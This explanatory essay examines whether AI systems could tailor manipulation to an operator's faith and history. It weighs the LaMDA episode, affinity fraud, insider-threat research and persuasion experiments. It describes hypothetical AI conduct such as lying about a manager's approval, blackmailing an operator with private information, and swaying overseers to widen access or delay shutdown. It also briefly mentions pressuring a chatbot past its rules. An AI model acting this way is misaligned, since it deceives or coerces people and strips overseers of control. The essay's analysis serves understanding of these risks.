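# Personalised manipulation by AI: can a person's religion and history be used to influence them?

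## What the claim says and how influence is measured

Personalised manipulation by AI happens when an AI system uses information about a person to steer their beliefs or decisions by deceiving them or getting around their judgement. Advertisers and political campaigns have long used a related practice called microtargeting, in which they choose or write messages for narrow groups or individuals based on their recorded traits. A conversational AI system can go further than a leaflet or an advert because it can hold a separate conversation with each person and write every reply specifically for them.

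The claim concerns operators, a smaller group than voters or shoppers. Operators run, supervise or work daily with an AI system and can make decisions about it, which may include widening its access, approving a doubtful result or delaying a shutdown. Some researchers fear that a system could learn an operator's faith, beliefs and life history and use them to obtain such a decision. Others accept that AI systems persuade people, but think that knowing the listener adds little to the effect of a good argument. Religion comes up often in this dispute because it may be a special case among the things a system could know about a person.

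The fear is really four claims in a row:

1. The system learns something personal about an operator, such as her religion or a bereavement.
2. It shapes its influence to fit what it has learned.
3. The fit adds something that a generic attempt lacks, meaning an attempt of the same kind and quality made without the personal knowledge.
4. The operator has the power to act on the result.

Any one of these can fail while the others hold. A system might work with someone for months without learning her religion, because she never mentions it. It might have her church on record and use that only to avoid scheduling meetings on Sunday mornings. It might rewrite an argument in the language of her church and persuade her only as much as the plain version would have. Or it might persuade her completely without changing the outcome, because a committee of five makes the decision.

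An AI system can be harmful even if one step in the chain from personal data to influence fails. If a generic argument sways most operators, the system can influence them without knowing anything about them, and hiding personal data from it would not protect them.

### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, concluded that LaMDA, a chatbot he had been testing, was a person. His job was to check it for bias, including religious bias. In one test he asked it to play a religious officiant in different countries and name its faith. He recalled in Mind Matters News' *Can AI Ever Be Sentient?* (2024) that LaMDA named the Jedi order for Israel, where any answer would show some bias.

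Lemoine then kept talking to LaMDA about religion out of his own curiosity. "And then one day it told me it had a soul," he said in Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient' thinks a chatbot* (2022). Lemoine, who calls himself a Christian mystic priest, reasoned that it was not his place to tell God where souls can go. In Twitter posts reproduced in The Convivial Society's *LaMDA, Lemoine, and the Allures of Digital Re-enchantment*, he wrote that his opinions about LaMDA's personhood and sentience rested on his religious beliefs, and that much scientific work remained. Google put him on leave for breaking its confidentiality rules and later dismissed him.

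Lemoine's own account is more careful than the headlines were. In TechTarget's *Ex-Google engineer Blake Lemoine discusses sentient AI*, he called LaMDA's sentience a working hypothesis and the evidence for it inconclusive. He said that sentience has no scientific definition and that he mainly wanted Google to study the system with the tools of psychology. He also thought the opposing view rested on faith. He said the head of Google's Responsible Innovation team told him that no evidence could change her mind, because programs cannot be sentient. This is his report of a private conversation, and he has an obvious interest in it.

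A Google spokesperson said in a statement reported by Fortune (2022) that the company's ethicists and technologists had reviewed Lemoine's concerns and told him there was "no evidence that LaMDA was sentient (and lots of evidence against it)". According to Axios' *Chatbot AI has a mind of its own, Google engineer claims* (2022), Google also said that hundreds of researchers and engineers had conversed with LaMDA and that it knew of no one else who had made such sweeping claims. Lemoine had a collaborator who conducted part of the published interview and who, he told TechTarget, saw more going on in older language models than he did. So he may not have been quite alone, though one or two people out of hundreds is still very few.

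Google also had an explanation for the transcript. The philosophers Curtis and Savulescu, who think LaMDA almost certainly has no inner life, quote a spokeswoman as saying that it "tends to follow along with prompts and leading questions". The published interview supports this. Near the start, Lemoine tells LaMDA he assumes it would like more people at Google to know it is sentient and asks if that is true, and the reply is yes. *Is LaMDA Sentient?* explains that Lemoine and his collaborator assembled the interview from nine conversations, editing some of their own prompts and changing the order in places but leaving LaMDA's replies verbatim. The Convivial Society recounts that when the journalist Nitasha Tiku tried the system herself, she got unremarkable answers until Lemoine coached her on how to phrase her questions.

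On whether the AI learns about a user, Lemoine says that LaMDA remembered him from one conversation to the next and that Google's AI can infer a user's religion. Both statements rest on his word, and the second is about Google's products in general.

Talk of a soul does seem well chosen for Lemoine, a priest, but he had brought up religion himself. When he asked LaMDA whether it was religious, it replied that it was spiritual and had no beliefs about deities. That is an odd answer if the aim was to win over a Christian priest, though less odd given that Lemoine is also a mystic who lists a Wiccan circle among his past affiliations. A system that simply followed his lead would have produced much the same transcript.

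Nobody measured whether any match between LaMDA's messages and Lemoine's religion or history made them more persuasive. The hundreds of Google employees who were unmoved can't serve as a comparison group, because the same message can affect different people differently. Their reactions don't show whether LaMDA gave Lemoine a different message. LaMDA may also have influenced him without using a profile. The writer Clive Thompson, whom The Convivial Society cites, noticed how often LaMDA's lines expressed a need for Lemoine, either for company or to plead its case. Such lines could work on a listener regardless of religion.

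Lemoine had the power to publish the transcript and to invite a lawyer to his house to talk to LaMDA, which he did, but he could not change Google's policy towards the system.

The claim that survives is that a person's beliefs shape how he reads a system's output, which is narrower than the fear of manipulation but still of interest. Hall's *The Gospel according to LaMDA* suggests how this might have worked for Lemoine. Christian interpreters traditionally give each passage of scripture two authors, one human and one divine, and a reader with that habit could understand how LaMDA computes its text and still believe there is someone behind it. This is a conjecture about Lemoine's mind, and faith does not determine which conclusion a person reaches. The newsletter's author would hardly have been surprised if someone had reached the opposite conclusion on similar religious grounds.

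None of this is evidence that LaMDA targeted Lemoine. He later acknowledged in an interview with Futurism that people, including him, might be projecting properties onto these systems, although he still believed they were sentient. In an op-ed covered by Fortune (2023), he called AI "incredibly good at manipulating people", but he was warning about users who might use it for harm. The one deliberate manipulation he describes involving LaMDA was his own attempt to use emotional pressure to get the system to do things it was not supposed to do, which he told TechTarget had worked.

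### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Suppose an operator must decide whether to give an AI system access to her company's payment records. The system might show her error logs suggesting that the access would fix a fault. She can check the logs and refuse. This is persuasion, which means changing someone's beliefs or choices by giving reasons they can inspect and reject. If the system falsely tells her that her manager has already agreed, it is manipulating her. If it threatens to reveal an affair it found in her email, it is coercing her. The threat changes the consequences of refusing but not her opinion of the request, so she may grant the access while still thinking it a bad idea.

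Personal knowledge can help with honest persuasion, deception and blackmail. An honest explanation may draw on the operator's old job as a nurse, and the lie about the manager works better if the system names the manager she trusts most. Blackmail requires a private fact. So an experiment in which a model blackmails somebody provides evidence about threats, but little evidence about whether tailored arguments change minds.

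The line between persuasion and manipulation is harder to draw. The definition depends on how the influence works and does not require intent. Lemoine noticed that LaMDA often claimed experiences it could not have had, such as being in a classroom. When he asked why, it replied, according to his transcript, that it was trying to empathise. He knew the claims were false, so they did not deceive him. Another user might have believed them and warmed to the system, and the influence would then have worked by deception, regardless of what was happening inside the model.

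A persuader can have personal knowledge about someone beforehand or gain it during the conversation. A profile is what a persuader knows about one person, such as their age, politics, faith, personality and past events. Tailoring means shaping a message or conversation to that profile, and it can begin before the conversation starts. For example, a system might have a record that an operator is a Baptist and a veteran, and build its opening around that. In-conversation adaptation needs no record. If the operator remarks that she distrusts the vendor, the system's next reply deals with the vendor. LaMDA seems to have done a good deal of this. Lemoine wrote that much of the shaping of its personas happens during the conversation.

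Using a stored profile and adapting during a conversation are harder to separate once a system has memory, because what an operator reveals in one conversation becomes part of her profile for later ones. They still call for different defences. A company can delete its records about an operator, but it can't easily stop a system from responding to what she types. The distinction also matters when interpreting experiments with live conversations, where even the generic version adapts to what people say. If adding a profile makes no difference in such an experiment, the result shows that the profile added little to the effect of adaptation, but the adaptation itself may still have influenced people.

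### Points, odds and the tailoring gain

The simplest measure is a scale from 0 to 100. People rate how far they agree with a statement, then read a message or talk to an AI system, and then rate the statement again. Researchers usually subtract the change in a control group that read or talked about something unrelated, because answers shift a little even without persuasion. An effect of 10 points means the average rating moved by 10 points more than it did in the control group. This could happen if one person in five moved by 50 points and the rest didn't change.

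The tailoring gain measures how much personal knowledge adds to a message's influence. It is the effect of the tailored message minus the effect of the generic one. If a generic conversation moves opinion by 10 points and a tailored one moves it by 10.5, the tailoring gain is 0.5 points. About 95% of the tailored conversation's effect would have happened without the profile, though a headline could truthfully report that a tailored AI conversation shifted opinion by 10.5 points.

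The subtraction only works if everything else stays equal, including the model, the topic and the length of the exchange. If an experimenter compares a tailored AI conversation with a generic human one, the result combines the effect of the profile with the effect of talking to an AI rather than a human.

When the outcome is a yes or no, such as whether a person changed sides, researchers often report an odds ratio. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so an even chance has odds of 0.5 / 0.5 = 1. An odds ratio of 1.8 raises those odds by 80%, to 1.8. Probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so the new probability is 1.8 / 2.8, or about 64%. The 80% increase in the odds has therefore raised the probability by about 14 percentage points. The same ratio changes the probability by different amounts at other starting points,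 raising a 10% chance to about 17% and a 90% chance to about 94%.

The standardised difference makes results comparable between studies that use different scales. It is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. If ratings on the 0 to 100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, the 10-point effect of the generic conversation is a standardised difference of 0.4, and the half-point gain from tailoring is 0.02.

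Differences that small are very hard to detect. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level, an experiment needs about 100 people in each group if the difference is 0.4 standard deviations, and about 39,000 if it is 0.02. Rating each person before and after can reduce these numbers, but the smaller difference still requires far more people. So when a study of a few hundred people finds no significant gain from tailoring, the result is good evidence against a large average gain but almost none against a small one.

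An average effect is also hard to apply to a single operator. A campaign that reaches ten million voters can benefit from a shift of half a point, but an operator who moves by half a point will almost always make the same decision she would have made anyway. The same average could also come from tailoring that had no effect on 99 people in 100 and moved the remaining one by 50 points. If an operator had enough authority, it would matter a great deal whether she was that one person.

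## The case that personalised manipulation is a serious risk

People who take this risk seriously point to several advantages of AI systems that are unremarkable on their own, and their case does not require a system to out-argue every human. Personal information is now easy to obtain, and a system can use it with each person in a patient, one-to-one conversation that no outsider sees. Swindlers exploited shared faith and personal history long before AI. In some organisations, manipulating a single well-placed person may be enough to do serious damage.

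Most of the writing behind these premises is about the public, meaning voters, customers or patients. The point about the well-placed person comes from personnel security, which deals with employees who betray their employer's trust. An argument about operators has to combine these two bodies of work.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi makes the broadest version of this case. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Floridi (2024) uses "hypersuasion" to mean AI's pervasive ability to limit and shape people's capacity to make free and independent decisions. Many of his examples involve recommender systems, which pick the next film or news story a person sees, so hypersuasion doesn't require anybody to make an argument. An operator who reads an AI system's summary of the error logs instead of the logs themselves is in much the same position as someone reading a recommended news feed, because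 in both cases the system has selected the information the person judges.

People can worry about AI manipulation without thinking AI is extraordinarily persuasive. McKenna (2025), in *Sophistry on steroids?*, cites research suggesting that AI is roughly as persuasive as humans in many contexts, and thinks some of the fears may be overblown. McKenna still worries, mainly because a few powerful actors could come to dominate the arguments people draw on when they discuss moral and political questions. That danger would remain even if every user received the same message.

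### Cheap information

Sandra Matz, a computational social scientist at Columbia Business School, compares the online world to the village of 500 people where she grew up. In a Thrive Global excerpt from her book *Mindmasters* (2025), she recalls that her neighbours could easily get her to do chores because they knew she was a crowd pleaser. She argues that computers now fill the neighbours' role because they can turn mundane records into intimate insights. Algorithms can predict a person's income from social media posts, for example, or the likelihood of depression from a phone's movements. Matz told Cox (2025), in an interview for Columbia's magazine, that a phone's location readings are little puzzle pieces that together give an intimate view of someone's life.

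For over a decade, Matz has studied and practised what she calls psychological targeting, which means influencing people's thoughts, feelings and behaviour based on their predicted psychological characteristics. She does not think it is always harmful. The same signs that might help an advertiser pick out a depressed teenager could also be used to prompt that teenager to get help early.

Floridi similarly argues that facts about a person used to sit in separate places where they were hard to connect, and that AI systems can now combine them into a detailed profile of that person's life, tastes and inclinations. This knowledge can also be more one-sided than it was in Matz's village. As a child she had no idea how the village worked, but over time she learned people's motives and whom she could trust with information. Someone using an AI system can't easily do the same, and the system may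 hold years of their messages while they know very little about how it produces its replies.

Information about someone does not by itself give power over them. Matz's neighbours knew which trait to appeal to, but they only wanted a chore done. A system might correctly infer that an operator is lonely and still have no argument that would persuade her to approve a doubtful test result. Even if data is easy to obtain, it is unclear how much current models can infer about their users and whether they would use those inferences unprompted.

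### Patient conversation

A chatbot can build a profile of a person from their conversations, as well as use one to influence them. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) describes research on the companion chatbot Replika, whose users fairly quickly began sharing intimate details of their lives. Replika had no long-term memory at the time. Three years later, *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (Lachman, 2026) warned that language models can mine hundreds of earlier conversations in which a person asked for relationship advice or talked about health and money.

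Burtell and Woodside give several reasons why an AI system might persuade better than a person. It can generate many possible replies and select the most persuasive, much as a politician might choose between drafts from a team of speechwriters. It does not tire, and an extra conversation often costs less than a human's time. A doctor who wants a patient to exercise more may not see the patient again for months, whereas a chatbot could check in at whatever interval worked best.

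They also cite Xiaoice, a companion chatbot explicitly designed for long conversations. In the company's own study, its sessions averaged 23 turns, compared with nine for text conversations between humans. The figure measures how long people talk, not how far they change their minds.

Burtell and Woodside also have doubts about how persuasive AI will be. An AI system lacks body language and first-hand experience, and a restaurant review is less useful when the reviewer can't taste food. People often distrust new technology, although they may also assume that a machine is more trustworthy than a person. People sometimes change their beliefs to match those around them, but in 2023 Burtell and Woodside thought it was unclear whether they would do so in a private conversation with an AI.

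Their claims about personalisation have weaker support than their claims about stamina and cost. They write that persuasion is most effective when it is personal, and cite consumer figures from the consultancy McKinsey: 76% of customers found impersonal recommendations frustrating, and 78% said they were more likely to buy again from companies that personalise. Frustration with a shop's recommendations is poor evidence that tailored arguments change people's minds.

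Lachman, a professor of digital media at Toronto Metropolitan University, writes that studies show personalised content to be 65 per cent more persuasive than messages from humans or from non-personalised AI. This figure combines two comparisons, so it doesn't show how much personalisation alone adds. He also doesn't say how persuasiveness was measured. If the figure refers to odds, an even chance of changing someone's mind would rise to about 62 per cent. If it refers to points on a scale, a shift of 10 points would become 16.5.

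Some of Lachman's other evidence concerns influence that requires no knowledge of the user's past. He cites preliminary research in which AI models affirmed users' actions 50 per cent more than humans did, and other research in which chatbots used guilt to keep people talking when they tried to say goodbye. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) lists personalisation as one of six mechanisms of AI persuasion. Others on the list, such as trust and rapport, could affect an operator whose history the system had never seen.

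Still, Lachman gives a good example of why personal knowledge might matter at work. He imagines a nurse who has used her employer's AI platform to talk about her poor sleep, her burnout and the financial stress of a recent divorce. The hospital is short of staff and offers extra shifts at a reduced rate, and she asks the chatbot whether to take them. It has enough information about her to make a strong case either way, and Lachman asks whom it is working for. The same question applies when an operator asks a supplier's chatbot whether to give the supplier's software more access, although the nurse, unlike the operator, has no say over the AI system.

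Ordinary commercial incentives could lead AI companies to manipulate their users, even if nobody builds a rogue system. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, an article on Schneier on Security by a security expert and a data scientist, notes OpenAI's announcement in January 2026 that it would soon test adverts in the unpaid version of ChatGPT. The article foresees AI companies profiting from manipulating their users for the benefit of advertisers and investors. That profit is a clear motive for influencing shoppers but a weaker one for influencing engineers who supervise an AI system, because a company that manipulates a business customer risks losing the whole contract.

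### Conversations that nobody else sees

When a political advert spreads falsehoods, journalists and angry members of the public can expose it. Lachman points out that governments don't typically police the content of political adverts beyond requiring transparency about funding, so much of the scrutiny comes from journalists and the public. That scrutiny depends on other people seeing the advert. Only one person sees a personalised chat, and Lachman argues that nobody monitors or audits it and that it leaves no trace.

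His argument is stronger for private chatbots than for many workplaces, where the exchange is text and an employer or provider can keep a copy. Lemoine's published transcript let strangers see how he had led LaMDA towards its answers. A record only helps if somebody reads it, though, and a reviewer who doesn't know the operator may miss a tailored remark that matters a great deal to her. Tailoring also makes it harder for recipients to find errors by comparing messages, as one of a hundred people might if they had all received the same misleading message.

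Secrecy of this sort also protects human swindlers. *Stopping Affinity Fraud in Your Community* (2023), a brochure from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains that the tight-knit structure of many groups can make it hard for officials to detect fraud inside them. Victims often try to work things out within the group instead of notifying the authorities, particularly when the swindler has used respected community or religious leaders to win others over.

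### Shared faith and affinity fraud

The SEC, which regulates American investment markets, uses the term "affinity fraud" for investment scams that prey on an identifiable group, such as a church or an immigrant community. According to the SEC's *Affinity Fraud*, the fraudsters often belong to the group or pretend to. Many run Ponzi schemes, paying earlier investors with money from new ones until the new money runs out.

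Frauds that target church members can involve large sums. The SEC alleged that a son and father-in-law touted their faith to target church members in a $20 million offering fraud. Financial Advisor covered another case, in which the SEC charged a self-described "social capitalist" in 2012 with swindling $11 million from investors in church congregations.

A third case suggests how quickly someone can acquire a religious identity. ThinkAdvisor (2019) reported the SEC's allegations against Kent Whitney, who had been in federal prison for an earlier investment scheme. After his release he was ordained as a minister through an online programme, and a month later he formed the Church for the Healthy Self. The SEC said the resulting $25 million Ponzi scheme made false promises to investors in the Vietnamese community of Orange County, California.

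These figures come from individual cases, several of which were still allegations when the reports appeared. They don't give a rate, because they don't show how many churchgoers heard a similar offer and turned it down.

The cases make it plausible that people lower their guard for someone who seems to share their faith. In an alert for faith communities, the SEC acknowledges that people may feel uncomfortable questioning someone they know and trust, especially a fellow member. It adds that the person selling the investment is sometimes an unknowing victim too, in which case the trust is sincere on both sides. If the allegations are true, Whitney's case also suggests that a persuader can profit from a faith without having a long history in it. That matters for AI because an AI system belongs to no congregation and could only imitate a member.

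It is much less clear that an AI system could get the same results. Much of the trust in affinity fraud passes between people, from a pastor to a congregation or from one investor to the next. An AI system in a private chat has no pastor or earlier investors to vouch for it. Most users will also know that they are talking to software, so they may find religious language from it odd. Affinity fraud typically makes one pitch to a whole community, which is closer to microtargeting than to a conversation built around one person's life.

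The cases also don't measure how much tailoring helped, because none has an untailored version to compare against. Ponzi schemes take money even from people who share nothing with the promoter, and it is unknown how much the Orange County scheme would have taken without the church.

Fraudsters also exploit ties other than religion. The SEC's *Affinity Fraud Cases* includes, from less than two months of 2023, schemes aimed at Tongan Americans, Haitian Americans, a religious community and law enforcement personnel. The man charged over the law enforcement scheme was a former corrections officer. The shared tie can therefore be a job, and people whose work might be expected to make them suspicious can also be targets.

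### One insider may be enough

Burtell and Woodside warn that if machines held most of a society's persuasive power, human beliefs might come to depend on the few people who administer the systems, or on the incentives of the machines themselves. Influencing an organisation could take far less persuasion, because a system that deals with hundreds of employees might need to win over only one, provided that person has enough authority.

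A single employee can matter a great deal to an organisation's security. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. Insiders are better placed to do harm than outsiders because they have legitimate access to valuable things, understand the organisation's security, and may have authority over colleagues. Martin and Mercer think the most dangerous insiders are those recruited and directed by a capable outside actor, such as a hostile state. They also recognise unwitting insiders, who do harm without knowing it. An operator who had come to believe a system's false account of a fault would be an unwitting insider.

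Most known insiders turn after joining an organisation, rather than joining in order to harm it. This fits the argument about AI, because hiring checks would miss many of the people who later cause harm. But it doesn't show that anyone persuaded them, since a debt or a grudge can be enough to turn an employee.

Martin and Mercer apply these ideas to AI systems that act as insiders themselves. This is a different problem from an AI system influencing a human insider, though they include covert influencing among the things an insider might do. They also warn that only limited evidence supports many personnel security practices. Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* that a system with harmful goals might try to undermine human oversight by manipulating employees of AI companies.

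Of the kinds of insider case, espionage has the best figures on motive. A popular account lists four motives under the acronym MICE: money, ideology, compromise or coercion, and ego. Charney (2014), in *The Psychology of Espionage*, traces this account to the memoir of Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979, and describes it as a more or less common-sense view. The list is based on a former officer's experience, not on a study. It doesn't include faith separately, but faith would presumably count as ideology.

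The US Defense Department's personnel security research centre, PERSEREC, keeps a database of American espionage cases drawn from press reports and scholarship. PERSEREC found that offenders since 1990 were more likely than earlier ones to have foreign ties and to spy because of divided loyalties, while money had become less common as a primary motive. According to a study by Katherine Herbig, cited in History News Network's *A Spy's Motivation*, fewer than one in five Americans charged with spying between 1947 and 1990 acted solely or primarily out of loyalty to another country, compared with about half since 1990.

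The share of spies motivated purely by money seems to have fallen even more steeply. Washingtonian reported that 74 percent of spies in the 1980s acted solely for money, compared with one of the 37 Americans caught spying inside the United States since 1990.

These numbers support the idea that attachments can matter more than money to someone deciding whether to betray an employer. Knowing about such an attachment might therefore be more useful to a persuader than a bribe. However, 37 is a small number, and it includes only people who were caught. The change may also reflect who was spying more than what works on people in general, since the later offenders were more often naturalised citizens with connections abroad. Loyalty to a country also differs from religious faith, although the two can overlap.

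A bigger problem with the comparison to AI is that these figures don't show how often recruiters succeed. An AI system that tried to turn an operator by appealing to her faith or her past would be acting as a recruiter. According to Washingtonian, however, most of the Americans caught spying since 1990 had not been recruited by a foreign agency. Their loyalties may well have moved them to spy, but in most cases no foreign recruiter had studied those loyalties and appealed to them.

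## The case that knowing the person adds little

Sceptics doubt that an AI system would gain much by studying an operator's loyalties or faith. They attribute AI's persuasive power to the amount of relevant information a chatbot provides. On this view, the same information would have about the same effect on someone with a different religion and past.

Felix Simon, who researches AI and news at Oxford, argues in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy* that the outsized power of microtargeting is a myth. The myth spread after the scandal over the data analytics company Cambridge Analytica and its role in the 2016 American presidential election and British EU referendum. He writes that later research has largely debunked the claims made for microtargeting, though he allows that personalisation "can help a bit".

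### Persuasion in parallel

The political scientist Alexander Coppock offers a reason to expect that knowing the person adds little. In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), he draws on a series of randomised trials to argue that when partisans on opposite sides receive the same information, their views shift in the same direction and by roughly the same amount. Suppose Democrats rate a policy at 70 out of 100 on average and Republicans rate it at 30. After both groups read a good article in its favour, the averages might rise to 75 and 35, leaving the 40-point gap unchanged.

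Coppock had reached a similar conclusion in his dissertation, *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable* (2016), which reports 20 survey experiments. People changed their minds slightly, in the direction of the information they received, regardless of their background. In a note to colleagues about a draft of the book, Coppock claimed more boldly that everyone moves in the same direction by about the same amount.

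The book also disputes the common view that information often backfires on people who dislike it. This matters for tailoring because, if a good argument regularly hardened its opponents' views, a persuader would need to know who the opponents were before using it.

The dissertation rests on a Bayesian model, in which people combine new evidence with what they already believe. Under Bayes' rule, a person's new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose two operators are deciding whether wider access would fix a fault, and both think a log entry is 1.5 times as probable if it would as if it would not. An operator who starts at 50% confidence ends at 60%, and one who starts at 20% ends at about 27%. Both become more confident because they agree on how strong the evidence is,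 even if their lives have nothing in common.

An operator who suspects a system of hiding its errors will give its log entries less weight than a colleague who trusts it. Knowing the person could therefore help a persuader by making the source seem more trustworthy, even if the argument is no better. Affinity fraud appears to work largely this way. Coppock's claim is about persuasive information, so it doesn't rule this out.

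### Noisy profiles and wrong guesses

If each message affects everyone equally, a persuader gains nothing by matching messages to people and should send everyone the message with the largest effect. A profile is useful only if the best message differs from person to person and the profile is accurate.

Suppose a plain message moves operators by 5 points, while a message tailored to an operator's faith moves her by 6 points if the system has her faith right and by 4 if it has it wrong. With a perfect profile, tailoring adds 1 point. With a profile that is right 75% of the time, the average effect is 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 4 = 5.5 points, so tailoring adds half a point. With a profile that is right 50% of the time, it adds nothing.

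A wrong guess about an operator's religion could also make her trust the system less. Suppose she finds it so presumptuous to be addressed in the language of someone else's religion that the message has no effect on her. If the system guessed correctly 75% of the time, the tailored message would move people by only 4.5 points on average, which is less than the plain one. The system would have to be right more than 83% of the time for tailoring to work better. These numbers are invented and are not an estimate of how much people mind such mistakes.

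Two Democratic consultants interviewed for Tech Policy Press' *Forget Deepfakes* said that many of today's microtargeting tools are poor and prone to error, although the article adds that generative AI could improve them. The objection that profiles are inaccurate is also weaker against a system that talks to the same operator every day, because it doesn't have to guess her religion if she has mentioned her church.

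Sceptics can also argue that a strong generic message leaves little room for personalisation to improve it. Bocconi University describes research suggesting that language models may be close to the limit of how persuasive a single political message can be. That research examined whether bigger models persuade better and didn't test the use of personal profiles. The limit also may not apply to a conversation, where a persuader can keep adding reasons.

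*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), a very large study of chatbot conversations, measured the gain from tailoring directly. In Simon's summary, personalising replies to people's attitudes and demographics "did not do very much".

### AI against debaters and canvassers

The experiments that best support the sceptics' explanation compare AI systems with expert human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered studies, whose plans were registered before data collection, covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and professional canvassers. Participants were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

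In the first three studies, the persuaders argued for positions on British policy, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the human experts, even when the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised and competed for £1,000 bonuses. The 19 canvassers in the third study had held a median of about 10,000 conversations each in their careers. They moved opinion by 6.9 points on a 100-point scale compared with a control conversation. AI moved it by about 12.8 points, 5.9 more, so the canvassers had not reached the limit of how far a conversation could shift opinion.

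In the fourth study, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Their persuader was either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.4 pence and the AI raised it by 17.2 pence.

Dividing one effect by the other gives a ratio of 2.7, though the figure in the paper's abstract is more than three. The ratio is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for the canvassers' effect runs from about zero to 12.8 pence. The difference between the two effects is more certain, at 10.8 pence with an interval from 6.4 to 15.1.

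#### Why the AI won

Hackenburg and colleagues gave the debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own record and see what the AI would have said at key moments. The coached debaters still lost to the AI at its normal speed. They tied with a constrained version, which had targets of 51 words per message and 92 seconds per reply to match the debaters' earlier pace.

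The constraint reduced the AI's checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the human and AI conditions, the average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could not distinguish the remaining difference between AI and human persuaders from zero. This suggests that the AI was more persuasive mainly because it could give people more information in the same conversation.

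People's ratings of their partners fit this explanation. With the constrained AI, ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much people had learned each fell by about 11.8 points, while ratings of how well people felt understood fell by 6.8. People also rated the constrained AI 7.5 points more human, but it was still less persuasive.

The explanation has some gaps. The constraint changed both speed and length, and a shorter reply has less room for facts and for answering what the other person has just said. Some of the lost effect could therefore have come from adapting less during the conversation, which is consistent with people feeling less understood. The link between claims and persuasion is also a correlation across a fairly small number of conditions.

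The amount of information explains the donations less well. Earlier work had found that dense information was less effective at getting people to take political action, so the researchers told the AI to focus on what individual donations achieve. Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasive mechanisms they were asked about. The largest gap was 15 points, for helping them form a concrete plan to give, while the gap for information about a donation's impact was 10.3 points. These ratings are hard to interpret, because someone who has just decided to donate may rate everything about the conversation more highly.

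#### Whether the AI had a profile

Hackenburg and colleagues describe no condition in which a persuader received a profile of the listener. They prompted the models to provide information or, in the donation study, to explain the effects of giving. They recorded participants' age and ideology in that study, but used them to adjust the statistical analysis. So AI systems can beat expert persuaders without knowing anything about the listener in advance.

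This is very good evidence that a profile is unnecessary, but it doesn't show how much one would add. With a profile, the AI's 12.8 points might have become 13, or 16. Only experiments that vary the profile can show whether the difference is small.

The effects of both AI and human persuaders had also shrunk substantially when the researchers contacted participants again, after a median of between about five and ten months. Participants in the donation study received a new £1 to divide, and the effect on giving was no longer detectable.

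### Attention and cost

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He thinks getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. He argues that these bottlenecks will limit the power of persuasive AI for the foreseeable future.

The experiments pay people to talk to a chatbot, which mostly removes the problem of getting their attention. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, says it is unclear how far people would hold such long, information-heavy conversations voluntarily. Elections offer a rough check outside the laboratory. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) reviewed the 2024 elections and concluded that the large effects many people had predicted from generative AI did not happen. Its reasons, as summarised in the Reuters Institute's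 *Generative AI and elections*, include the difficulty of reaching target audiences and the limited effectiveness of AI-driven microtargeting.

Simon expects people to find reasons to discount information they disagree with, but Coppock finds that people's views generally move towards it. Both could be partly right if people avoid unwelcome information when they can but respond to it once they have read it. A survey experiment would then show only the response.

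Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuasion by language models costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, after allowing for the cost of reaching people. That saving of between a quarter and about a half would be useful to a campaign but would hardly transform campaigning. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* that the same research found chatbots and traditional methods equally persuasive, and that traditional methods currently scale better.

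The persuasion part of that calculation may already be out of date. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested seven recent models in two survey experiments and found that they outperformed standard campaign adverts. If reaching a voter costs the same and more of those reached change their minds, each persuaded voter costs less, but better models don't make strangers start the conversation.

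Of the sceptics' reasons, the attention argument carries over least well from elections to the workplace. It is much weaker for operators than for voters because operators read the system's output as part of their job, and may do so for hours a day. The system doesn't have to find them or compete with television for their attention.

### A system that needs no profile

People who worry about operators being manipulated can accept nearly all of this without being reassured, because a generic argument could also talk an overseer into a bad decision. If anything, the risk is wider, because a system that doesn't need personal knowledge isn't limited to influencing people it has learned about.

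The reply is good, but accepting it means dropping the claim that an operator's faith and history are what make her vulnerable, which makes affinity fraud and espionage much less relevant. It also changes which defences look worthwhile. Judging by the debaters' tie, limiting how much the system can say and how quickly might do more to protect an operator than deleting its records about her.

The debaters' tie came from conversations about public policy between strangers, though, and operators differ from those participants in ways that could make them easier or harder to persuade. An engineer who knows the payment system better than the AI does has less to learn from it and is better able to spot a mistake. But much of what she knows about a fault may come from the AI's own report, leaving her little independent knowledge to check its claims against.

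An AI can also manipulate an operator without a profile, by winning them over with false claims. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, some models made more accurate claims on average than the human persuaders, while others made far less accurate ones. The AI Security Institute found that techniques that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

A person can be given too many claims to check, even if all of them are true. The policy conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and 37 claims in that time would leave about 23 seconds for each, including reading and replying. Most participants in a timed chat had little chance to stop and look things up, but an operator at work usually can. If she doesn't, she is accepting reasons she could have checked.

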